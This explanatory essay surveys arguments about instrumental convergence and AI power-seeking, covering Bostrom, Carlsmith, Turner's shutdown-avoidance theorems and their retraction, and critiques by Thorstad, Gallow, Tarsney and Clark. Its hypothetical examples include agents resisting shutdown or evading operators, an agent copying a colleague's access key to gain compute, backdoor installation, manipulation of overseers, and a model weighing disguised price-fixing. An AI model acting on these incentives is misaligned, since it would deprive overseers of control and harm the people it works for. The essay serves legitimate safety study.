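Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to a world with exactly one million paperclips and 0 to any other world. It makes the paperclips, counts them, and is 99 percent sure that it has succeeded. It could have miscounted, or some of the paperclips might not meet the specification. A second count would make it 99.9 percent sure, adding 0.009 to its expected utility, and a third would make it 99.99 percent sure, adding 0.0009. The gains keep shrinking but never reach zero. If the only alternative is to do nothing, an expected-utility maximizer will keep counting, and it has a reason to acquire better instruments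 and more computers to count with.

The goal has bounded utility because no outcome has a utility above 1. The agent may even have fully achieved the goal on the first day. But it maximizes expected utility, which depends on how sure it is that it has achieved the goal, and it can always become slightly surer. The bound limits how much utility the agent can gain, but not how many resources it will use to gain it.

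According to Bostrom, this continues as long as more resources have no relevant downside for the agent and no other action has higher expected utility. A penalty on effort can therefore stop it. If each further count subtracts 0.001 from the agent's score, the second count is still worthwhile because it gains 0.009. The third would gain only 0.0009, which is less than the penalty, so the agent stops after the second.

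The penalty has to apply to everything the agent might use. If it applies only to the agent's own counting, the agent could build another machine to count without penalty, much as Omohundro's self-improving system builds a second program to get around a restriction on changing its own code. The penalty must also be part of the agent's objective. If an operator instead cuts the agent off after two counts, the agent still has a reason to want a third, and so to evade the operator.

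An agent that only has to be 99 percent sure, by contrast, has no reason to continue after the first count. But this threshold doesn't by itself rule out extravagant plans. Seizing a steelworks might make success 99.9 percent certain, which meets the threshold just as ordering some wire does. Which plan the agent chooses depends on how it searches for plans and what else it cares about. An agent that accepts the first adequate plan will probably be harmless if ordinary plans come up first.

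People usually have both kinds of protection. A person whose job is to make 32 paperclips gets tired and has other things to do, and nobody expects certainty. The example shows that a small goal is not enough to make an agent safe, but it doesn't show how often real systems would have neither protection.

### From useful means to catastrophe

The argument so far is about incentives, and an incentive to gain resources is a long way from the end of human control. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, sets out the steps in between. The argument he examines has six premises about what will happen by 2070:

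1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer significant power, such as scientific research or hacking. They will make plans to achieve objectives, and they will understand what they could gain from power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that do so but still look attractive to deploy.
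4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. This will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, and arrived at roughly 5 percent for all of them together. In May 2022, he raised this to more than 10 percent. He originally gave the first claim a probability of about 65 percent, which implies about 8 percent for the other five together if the first is true. Someone can accept that power is useful and still disagree with him about the rest.

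Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence in the third and fourth claims. It leads him to expect that when a capable planner has a problematic objective, its misbehaviour will generally include seeking power. He contrasts this with an AI system that runs an electrical grid and, because of a flaw in its objective, sends electricity to only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town could suffer badly, but its people can find the fault and take the system off the grid. The system would be seeking power if it hacked into more computers to improve its planning, or resisted when people tried to remove it. Carlsmith thinks systems that don't seek power are less dangerous because their harm is limited by the power they already have, and because they won't fight to keep it.

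The sociotechnical account handles cases like the flawed grid system that doesn't seek power well. Defenders of this account might fairly object that Carlsmith is too confident that people will find and correct such faults, given how long disputes over rent-setting software have lasted. But those disputes are between people with different interests, while Carlsmith is concerned about a system that would itself be a party to the conflict.

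He calls convergence an empirical claim. A system might fully understand that power would help and still never consider plans to seize it, because training had discouraged such plans. He would regard this as very good news, but he suspects that it would be a "delicate dance" to train a system that reasons accurately about the world and reliably overlooks one useful kind of plan.

Most people don't devote their lives to gaining power, which might seem to count against the claim. Carlsmith replies that most people wouldn't find the likely return from founding a billion-dollar company worth the effort, but would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. This is a good reply if the question is whether people respond to easy opportunities. Carlsmith also concedes that law, ethics and rivals of similar ability restrain most people most of the time, so the danger from AI depends partly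 on how many of these restraints would apply to it.

Carlsmith also cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated room. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to seize the movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place. The hiders had no use for the ramps, but the seekers could use them to get over the hiders' walls. The result shows that trial-and-error training can teach agents to control resources that nobody rewards them for controlling. It is weaker evidence on whether agents would defy their designers, because the designers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

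### Counting the goals that favour staying on

Omohundro and Bostrom claim that certain means help with most goals, but neither counts the goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) found a way to count them using a *Markov decision process*, a simplified model of an environment with a set of possible states and actions that move the agent between them with known probabilities. A *reward function* represents a goal by giving each state a number. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every state, and an *optimal* policy earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues asked how many reward functions make a given action optimal.

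Suppose an agent has to choose one of three states and then stay there for ever. It can be shut down, live in a library or live in a garden. Suppose also that the rewards are 3, 2 and 1, in some order. There are six ways to assign them:

| Reward of 3 | Reward of 2 | Reward of 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Library | Garden | Shut down |
| Shutdown | Garden | Library | Shut down |
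| Library | Shutdown | Garden | Stay on |
| Library | Garden | Shutdown | Stay on |
| Garden | Shutdown | Library | Stay on |
| Garden | Library | Shutdown | Stay on |

Shutdown ranks first in two of the six orderings, so staying on is optimal in the other four. None of the reward functions includes a bonus for survival. Staying on is optimal more often because two of the three end states leave the agent on. If there were a thousand end states and only one were shutdown, shutdown would rank first in just one of every thousand orderings.

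The proof works by exchanging the rewards for shutdown and the library, which turns each of the two orderings that rank shutdown first into one that ranks the library first. Every goal that favours shutdown is therefore paired with one that favours staying on. The two orderings that rank the garden first also favour staying on, and they are not paired with any that favour shutdown.

The theorem extends this reasoning to much larger environments. Any reward function's rewards can be reassigned among the states in many ways. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many of these reassignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. If the larger set also contains an extra outcome that could be the best one, then for at least one reward function, more reassignments favour the larger set. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, if a ghost catches the player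 immediately, the game ends in a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though most of them are unlike the game's actual score.

### Power as an average over goals

To measure the power a state gives an agent, Turner and colleagues draw many possible reward functions, work out how well an optimal agent starting from that state would do under each, and take the average. They make two corrections. They leave out the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't control, and they rescale the total so that it represents reward per step. In symbols,

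power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s) − R(s)].

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s onward. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. If γ is 0.9, each step's reward counts for 90 percent as much as the previous step's.

Suppose the reward for each state is an independent random number, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so the agent receives the same reward R at every step, and V = R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1 − γ). Subtracting R leaves γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. The average value of R is 1/2, so a shutdown state has power 1/2.

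Now suppose the agent can choose either of two permanent end states. It will pick the one with the higher reward, so its power is the average of the larger of two random numbers. The chance that both numbers fall below some value x is x². The average of the larger one is therefore 1 minus the area under x² between 0 and 1, or 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. Having a choice raises the agent's power from 1/2 to 2/3.

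With n permanent end states to choose from, the same calculation gives n/(n + 1). An agent with 99 of them has power 0.99, and doubling that to 198 raises its power only to about 0.995. In this example, more options are always better on average, but after the first few they help only slightly. By contrast, the share of orderings that rank shutdown first keeps falling toward zero. The theorem can therefore show that nearly all goals favour staying on without showing that they favour it by much. If staying on is difficult or risky, it might not be worth the effort for many of those goals.

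### What the theorem assumes

The theorem applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely. Real agents have incomplete information and make mistakes. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but expect the main conclusions to still hold, because reinforcement learning is meant to bring policies closer to the optimum.

Their result about shutdown also assumes that the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cares only about the next step has no general reason to keep its options open. If the rewards for two possible next states are drawn from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to prefer either one. Anyone applying the theorem to a real system would therefore need to know how far ahead the system plans.

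The word "most" depends on counting every reassignment of rewards equally. Turner and colleagues note that some may be more likely than others in practice. Designers don't choose rewards at random, and a company that wants its product to shut down on request could pick one of the uncommon goals that favour shutting down. The count also depends on how the model divides the world into states. If the library and the garden were combined into a single "still running" state, shutdown would rank first in half of the orderings instead of a third.

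Power in this theorem means having options, and the agent in the three-state example gains them without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, but they say they do not yet understand formally when seeking power disempowers others. So the theorem supports the claim that staying in operation is useful for many goals, but a separate argument is needed to show that this would bring agents into conflict with people.

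### From optimal policies to trained systems

A follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), drops the assumption that the agent is optimal and considers any way of making decisions that depends on an adjustable setting. Suppose a program picks option A when a dial is set to 1 and option B when it is set anywhere from 2 to 6. The program isn't maximizing anything, but it picks B at five of the six settings. The paper calls a decision-maker *retargetable* if changing its setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another in this way. If B leads to more outcomes than A, for instance because A is death, a retargetable decision-maker will choose B at most settings. A program that picks A at every setting is not retargetable and has no such tendency.

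In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extend the counting argument to trained agents. They define a *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every goal consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some further simplifying assumptions, including that each compatible goal is equally likely, an agent that can avoid shutdown in a new situation will probably do so. Training does not determine what the agent values in that situation, so the counting argument still applies.

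The assumption that all goals are equally likely is hard to reconcile with how trained agents behave. The CoinRun agent, for example, kept running to the end of the level after the researchers moved the coin. Many other goals fitted its training equally well, including a preference for standing still in any new level. The agent learned something closely associated with its past rewards, which a random draw from all the compatible goals would rarely have produced.

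Turner now rejects the application of his theorem to trained systems. In May 2023, he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his blog post about the result, saying that its narrow technical claims are correct but that it is "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives a "cripplingly unrealistic picture" of the role of reward. The theorem treats reward as what the agent pursues, whereas reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust the system, making the behaviour that preceded a high reward more likely. The trained system may not represent that reward or try to obtain more of it. Turner says that the follow-up paper treats reward functions more realistically.

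His retraction removes much of the mathematical support for predicting that reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking agents. It weakens the informal argument less, because Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith assume only a system that plans effectively toward some goal, wherever the goal came from. Agents built on language models often get their goals from a typed instruction. Claude Code, for example, works toward whatever condition its user enters after /goal, so it is fairly literally retargetable. But users enter conditions such as passing tests and page scores, which are far from a random sample of possible goals, and the model's training also affects how it pursues them.

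## Whether useful means will be pursued to a dangerous degree

A means can be useful to an agent that never pursues it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

1. Some means would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means.
3. They are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

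Bostrom reasons that if a means would help agents, they will pursue it. An argument for catastrophe also has to show how far they would go to get it. Thorstad gives the example of money, which nearly everyone has a use for. He hopes to get paid every month, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Hardly anyone tries to rule the world, and Thorstad thinks most people would find the prospect unappealing even if they expected to succeed.

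In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow gives a non-moral reason for not pursuing a useful means. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Carlsmith remarks that people would cross the street for a billion-dollar check. This is a fair answer to Gallow, since a very capable agent might find power as easy to get as the check. But it doesn't answer Thorstad, who would object to robbing the bank even if the robbery were easy.

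However, Thorstad's third claim is about a tendency across a wide range of agents, which is more than Carlsmith's argument requires. Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to seek power on a large scale, and precautions can be warranted even if few systems would do so.

### What a count of goals can show

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' theorem is about avoiding shutdown, not taking control from people. In the argument for catastrophe, resistance to shutdown mainly explains why people couldn't stop an agent that was already seizing control. The theorem's definition of power also fits an agent that wants to be in the best position to save the whales.

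Thorstad next objects that a small change to the environment reverses the count. In the earlier example with a shutdown state, a library and a garden, staying on was best in four of the six orderings. The change replaces the shutdown state with a region that Thorstad calls Dreamland, which has four rooms where the agent can only count sheep. The agent can settle in any room but can never leave Dreamland.

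There are now six places, which can be ranked in 720 ways, and each place comes first in 120 of them. One of the four rooms in Dreamland therefore comes first in 480 rankings, and the library or the garden in 240. Shutting down was best under only one third of the goals, but going to Dreamland is best under two thirds. That share would rise to 90 percent if Dreamland had 18 rooms.

If the number of states is a good guide to behaviour, designers can make agents safe by offering them enough nearly identical rooms. If it is a bad guide, because any sensible agent would treat those rooms as practically the same, then a large number of states is not evidence of what an agent will choose. The rooms should count as one place, but that requires an explanation of why the library and the garden should count as two.

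It is surely a bad guide. A robot that wants to deliver coffee can't do so from any room in Dreamland, however many there are. This saves the informal argument for instrumental convergence, since coffee, paperclips and most other things people ask for are in the outside world. But the argument then depends on an assumption about what agents' goals concern, and the theorem was attractive because it seemed to need none.

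Thorstad also doubts that we can infer much about any actual agent from the rearranged goals. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, but Thorstad was never at much risk of becoming that person. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, there are four possible actions, and helping her comes first in only a quarter of the orderings. Thorstad is no more likely to commit a crime than before, because the values he got from his upbringing are not a random ordering of the list.

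The same reasoning applies to a trained agent to the extent that its training resembles an upbringing. It is another reason to doubt Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that every goal compatible with an agent's training is equally likely.

### What random desires would favour

Gallow grants the assumption that Thorstad rejects. He supposes that an agent's desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and works out what the agent would probably choose. In a one-off decision between any two options, the agent is equally likely to prefer either, because each set of desires that favours one is matched by an equally likely set that favours the other. Gallow finds three biases in decisions with more options or several stages.

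The agent leans toward options that leave less to chance. For example, it might choose among one option with a certain outcome and two that are each an even gamble between two other outcomes. If the values of all five outcomes are drawn independently from the same bell curve, a gamble tends to have a middling value because it averages two of them. The certain option is the best of the three about 37 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for each gamble, and it is also the worst more often than either gamble is.

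The agent also tends to favor choices that leave it more options later. If it can take one prize today or wait and choose from four others, it takes today's prize only if that is the best of the five, so it waits four times out of five.

The agent's third bias is toward keeping its current desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, but would certainly choose *a* if it changed its desires now. Keeping its desires leaves two possible outcomes, while changing them leaves one. If each of the three is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even this item on Bostrom's list, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

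Gallow doubts that these biases amount to a preference for survival or for power over people. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. A bias toward more choices favours roulette. The example is contrived, since staying alive normally brings more choices, but it shows that a bias toward more choices is not always a preference for survival.

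He also points out that a world without people might offer an agent fewer choices, because other agents force decisions on it. A plan to eliminate people might leave much to chance, because the plan would depend on how they fought back. An option can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

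Gallow's model has a serious weakness because it treats the value of each possible world as independent of all the others, which isn't how ordinary goals work. An agent that wants coffee in one world also wants it in a world that differs only in the weather. When goals group worlds together like this, an agent can gain from controlling whatever distinguishes the groups.

Gallow's result about pairs of options also leaves open how an agent is likely to begin. Even if an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans, most of the best plans could start with acquiring better technology, just as most plans in the prize example start with waiting. In an online reply to critics, he acknowledged two opposing biases. Many plans may begin with a bid for power, which favours that beginning, but those plans may leave more to chance, which counts against it. He was not confident which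 bias would be stronger.

### When power can be ranked without knowing the goal

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) responds to Gallow and to an earlier working paper by Thorstad, *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and how probable it can make them. If one position offers everything that another offers and something more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose it. If the better position extends the range in every direction, practically any agent that cares about the outcome will choose it, and will accept some loss or risk to get there.

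This covers several of the usual examples. An agent that stays in operation can normally do nothing, so it can still get whatever shutting down would have given it, and it has other options too. An agent with free information can ignore it. Money and computing power fit less exactly, because the assumption that they help with every goal is an idealization.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no ranking by power can predict the more likely choice in all of them. His proof uses a case like this one. A restaurant will serve a diner one of four dishes at random. The diner can strike one dish, leaving a one-in-three chance of each of the others, or have the restaurant favour one dish, giving it a one-in-two chance and each of the others one in six. One diner values three of the dishes at 1 and the fourth at 0, while another values one dish at 1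 and the other three at 0. The table gives each diner's expected utility from striking a dish, favouring a dish, and simply choosing the dish.

| Diner | Strike a dish | Favour a dish | Choose the dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one dish | 1 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Likes one dish | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The diner who is easy to please should strike a dish, and the one who is hard to please should favour a dish, so nobody can say which option gives more power without knowing something about the diners' tastes. But choosing the dish outright is at least as good as any other option for both of them. Similarly, an agent that could bring about any outcome it liked would have no better position to move to, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because expected utility changes gradually as the available probabilities change. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to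 predict behaviour better for agents with a good chance of getting such power.

The agent may still gain little or nothing from total control. A diner who dislikes only one dish does just as well by vetoing it as by choosing the whole meal. Suppose an agent values full success at 1 and failure at 0, and would fail completely if a bid for total control went wrong. The bid is worth making only if it is more likely to succeed than the agent is to achieve its goal without it. A coffee robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time with its off switch intact would need a bid with a better than 96 percent chance of success. An agent whose goal people would almost never allow might have only a 1 percent chance of achieving it peacefully, so it would gain from a bid with a 2 percent chance.

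Tarsney gives similar exceptions for agents whose prospects are already good or for whom seeking power has serious downsides. He expects the theory to predict much less in a world of many strong competitors, where nobody can hope for absolute power and trying to gain more is very risky.

More power for one agent also doesn't always mean less for another. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza, and each would accept any toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the pizza. They would compete for power only if they wanted different toppings and would not give way, which is the situation people fear with AI.

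### The loss from shutdown, whatever the goal

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to avoid having to decide which goals are likely. If a goal requires an agent to keep operating for some time, shutdown before it finishes makes success less likely. A 4 percent chance of being switched off lowers a coffee robot's chance of success by four percentage points, and does the same for a tea robot.

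Gallow considers every possible desire, including a desire to be shut down, while Clark considers only goals that need continued operation, so the two don't contradict each other. Clark's narrower scope is sensible because people mostly build agents to get things done, but it leaves out an agent that can hand its task to another machine.

Clark's argument also requires a "settled" agent, one that sees no corrective value in human intervention. Russell's theorem already shows that an agent uncertain of its goal may welcome the off switch as a source of information about that goal. Clark adds that even an agent certain of its goal may value people who catch its mistakes. Suppose the coffee robot spills the coffee on 10 percent of trips. If its overseers prevent half of the spills but needlessly stop 4 percent of the trips that would then have succeeded, its success rate rises from 90 to 91.2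 percent.

Even for a settled agent, the argument establishes the direction of the incentive but not its size. Hardware failure, like human intervention, makes every lengthy goal less likely to succeed, and an agent might reasonably worry about it more. If an agent behaves well, people have little reason to intervene, so it gains almost nothing by preventing them. Clark writes that the incentive then "exists in sign and vanishes in force". If the chance of intervention is one in a million, almost any effort to reduce it will hinder the agent's goal more than it helps. The danger is greater from an agent that expects people to object strongly to its goal, so it matters how far trained goals will be from what people want.

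### How far trained goals will miss

Tarsney uses random goals to represent ignorance and does not claim that training will produce anything like them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a formal reason to expect large errors anyway. They study an agent that maximizes a fixed proxy for what its designers want, where the proxy depends only on outcomes.

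Marklund and colleagues compare two kinds of failure. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network will fall over and lie on the floor, which is useless but safe. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random score might make the world unrecognizable. They call a result catastrophic if it is worse than a threshold set between these two outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to produce a catastrophic result unless the designer supplies a prohibitively large amount of information about what people want.

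Information about what people value can be measured in bits. When a person says which of two answers is better, the choice conveys at most one bit, so a million such comparisons convey at most a million bits. Language models also learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of which is about what people value. But a system that has read this information may not have goals that reflect it.

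The theorem shows a danger of extreme optimization, in which an agent knows its environment and finds the policy that scores best on the proxy. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign, and they prove that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount can both prevent catastrophe and produce valuable results. They also contrast outcome-based objectives with objectives that judge actions directly, for example by how closely an agent imitates people. In their model, as in the sociotechnical account, the harm comes from what the proxy omits. That harm doesn't depend on the agent seeking power as an intermediate step.

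Experiments provide evidence of smaller errors. Thorstad cites a simulated agent that was supposed to water tomatoes but was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but in levels with plenty of keys it collected the keys and ignored the chests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

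Thorstad accepts that training will often miss its target to some degree. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would count as misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Catastrophe requires a much larger error. The agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, which Thorstad calls *catastrophic underweighting*. Or it might value some other goal so highly that the gains it could achieve would outweigh that harm, which he calls *rapid swamping*.

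Thorstad thinks capable language models are unlikely to make such errors. Russell imagined a superintelligent system that, when told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, which refused and explained that the purpose of a cure was to save lives and prevent suffering. He also argues that broad training makes mistakes like those of the agent that hoarded keys less likely, and that many of the standard examples come from very simple systems.

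This is a good reply to the fear that a system will take its instructions too literally, but it is less convincing as evidence of what a system will do when it has something to gain. In the vending-machine test, Claude Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as unethical, then later in the same run considered a disguised pricing agreement. A system can understand human values without acting on them, and one that wanted to disempower people would have reason to give the reassuring answer.

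Neither side has shown how large the errors will be in agents much more capable than today's. Marklund and colleagues show that the errors could be disastrous if an agent optimizes a fixed proxy hard enough. Thorstad gives some reason to expect better outcomes from systems that learn a lot about people before they learn to pursue tasks.

### An agent with several goals

Trained agents may have several goals, some of them moral. This weakens the example of the agent that keeps counting its million paperclips. That agent continues because using more resources has no downside for it, but there would be a downside if it also cared about people. If another count would add 0.0009 to its expected utility but would take electricity from a hospital, even a modest concern for the patients would stop it.

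A ceiling on a goal also becomes more useful when the agent cares about something else. Suppose an agent loses 1,000 points if people lose control of their future and gains 1 point for each paperclip. It will accept the loss for 1,001 paperclips, which is a case of rapid swamping. If paperclips can never be worth more than 500 points in total, it won't accept the loss for any number of them. The ceiling didn't restrain an agent that cared only about paperclips, because that agent lost no points when people lost control.

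These concerns would still allow many smaller forms of power-seeking. An agent could get more computing power, better information and fewer interruptions without harming anyone enough to trouble it. The claim that capable agents will often pursue useful means is therefore much easier to defend than the claim that they will pursue them to the point of catastrophe.

It also matters whether an agent weighs a moral concern against other gains or treats it as a strict constraint. Clark considers an agent whose goal really is human welfare. It has no reason to destroy humanity, since that would defeat its purpose, but it might have a reason to manipulate the few people who can overrule it. If it adds up the welfare of eight million people, a small gain for everyone else would outweigh the harm of manipulating eight overseers. An agent with a strict constraint against manipulating anyone would not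 do it, however large the gain.

But constraints have gaps. A constraint against harming people might not stop an agent from making itself indispensable or gradually persuading its overseers to intervene less. People also relax their constraints, and Thorstad says he would relax his own scruples from time to time, though never dramatically. Developers can test whether an agent resists small temptations, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance of near-absolute power, the situation in which Tarsney expects the incentive to be strongest.

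## How coherent an agent each explanation requires

Arguments about power-seeking usually describe an agent that consistently pursues one stable goal. Tarsney, for example, assumes an expected-utility maximizer, though he doubts the usual argument that advanced systems will become one. Language models don't obviously fit this description. The same model can give different answers to the same question, and it takes on whatever task the next user gives it. An agent's *coherence* is how far its choices fit one stable set of goals, and the two explanations require very different degrees of it.

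### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap anything it has for something it prefers. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A and a dollar, then B for C and a dollar, then A for B and a dollar. The agent accepts all three offers and ends up with A again, but $3 poorer. The trader can repeat this until the agent has no money left.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) defines a money-pump argument as one in which someone who breaks a supposed rule of rationality eventually pays for something they could have kept for free, despite knowing from the start which choices lay ahead.

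AI safety researchers have used the idea to predict how machines will behave. They argue that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to losses of this kind, and that a sufficiently advanced agent won't leave itself open to them, so it will act as if it maximizes expected utility. Omohundro seems to have been the first to argue this, in 2007.

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

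- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble that might yield X to the same gamble with Y in place of X.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

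The agent that lost $3 violates transitivity. Completing the argument requires showing that violating any of the other conditions also guarantees a loss.

### Preferences with gaps

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, argues that nobody has shown that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid needless losses. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention losses, and the arguments that do mention them fail, he says, to show that an agent's preferences must be complete.

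Thornley gives the example of someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither to the other. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. If they still have no preference, they have what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*, which completeness rules out.

A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose the person has the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and they accept, since they don't prefer what they have. The trader then offers the egg alone for the album, and they accept again. They now have the egg without the dollar. Doody, in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, holds that incomplete preferences leave agents open to money pumps.

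According to Thornley, the person's preferences allow this loss but don't force it. The person can follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, they would then refuse the egg alone and keep the album. If their strict preferences are transitive and they can see which offers are coming, they can follow this rule without ever acting against a preference.

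An agent that follows this rule is safe from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, but no single scale describes its choices, because they depend on what it has turned down before. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions assume completeness, so Thornley thinks they don't establish those conditions either. The agent with circular preferences still loses its $3, but an agent can avoid circular preferences in many ways without becoming an expected-utility maximizer.

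An agent with gaps in its preferences can still be unsafe. It could be unable to rank two options, such as the egg and the album, and still strongly prefer either of them to being switched off.

### How much the argument predicts

The philosopher Adam Bales doubts that developers would remove every weakness a money pump could exploit. A weakness does harm only if somebody finds and uses it, and real swindlers mostly rely on lies or better information, which consistent preferences don't protect against.

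Bales gives the example of a company board that decides by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. Each member's preferences can be consistent, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies with such boards still do well enough. Bales expects development to bring AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, especially where exploitation is a serious risk, but not to make them maximize it fully.

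Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a different objection in 2018, which Bales shares. He argued that almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. Someone could describe the agent that lost $3 as wanting C at noon, B at one o'clock and A at two, each enough to pay more than a dollar for it. On that description, it got everything it wanted. A robot that only twitches is also a perfect maximizer if its utility is 1 when it twitches and 0 otherwise.

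We therefore cannot predict what an agent will do from the fact that it maximizes expected utility, unless we also know what its utility depends on. Predicting that it will seek power requires assuming that its goals concern results in the world, such as delivered coffee or finished paperclips. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure toward such goals. This is plausible, and Bales would accept something like it, but experiments are needed to determine how strong the pressure is and how far it has already shaped real systems.

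### What each explanation needs

The sociotechnical explanation requires almost no coherence from the system. Suppose a landlord uses a rule that adds 2 percent to the rent of any flat that was rented within a week. The rule doesn't involve planning or any record of earlier decisions. If most landlords in a town adopt it, rents will rise until flats take longer than a week to fill, and tenants may suffer much like those in the two-landlord example.

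The rule's errors do have to be mostly in the same direction. If a faulty program raised half the rents by $100 and lowered the other half by $100, some tenants would suffer badly, but tenants as a group would pay no more than before. A narrow objective biases the errors in one direction because it leaves out the same things every time. The system doesn't have to be persistent, because the company runs it every month.

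An agent that seeks resources for one task needs to be coherent only within that task. Suppose an agent has until evening to train a model, and its computers are too slow. At step 10 it copies a colleague's access key, and at step 40 it uses the key to run jobs on a larger cluster. The theft is useful only if the agent still has the same aim 30 steps later, but it doesn't matter what the agent would want the next day.

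A sustained attempt to gain control requires goals that stay the same across tasks. An agent that installs a backdoor in a company's network gains nothing unless something with the same goal uses it later. A language model often starts a session without remembering the last one, so the goal would have to persist in its trained parameters or in notes it left behind. Many copies of the model could also pursue the goal at once, since they have the same parameters. But if the goal changes with the wording of each prompt, the copies will pursue conflicting goals.

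Suppose a plan needs five sessions in a row to act on the same hidden goal. If each session does so 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, the plan works 59 percent of the time. If that rate drops to 50 percent, the plan works about 3 percent of the time. Real plans can survive some failures, and an agent could try again, but an unsteady goal makes a long plan much harder to carry out.

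Even an agent that tries to seize control doesn't have to be an expected-utility maximizer. People with preferential gaps and changeable tastes have taken over countries. They needed one ambition that lasted long enough and that their other wishes didn't override.

### Measuring coherence in language models

For *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein asked acquaintances to list 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five other people ranked the 60 by intelligence, and six more ranked them by how well a consistent set of goals explains their behaviour. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, whether they were living creatures, organizations or AI models. The survey led to an attempt to measure how coherently AI systems fail.

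The raters disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Sohl-Dickstein also acknowledges that clever creatures may look incoherent only because people have trouble following their plans.

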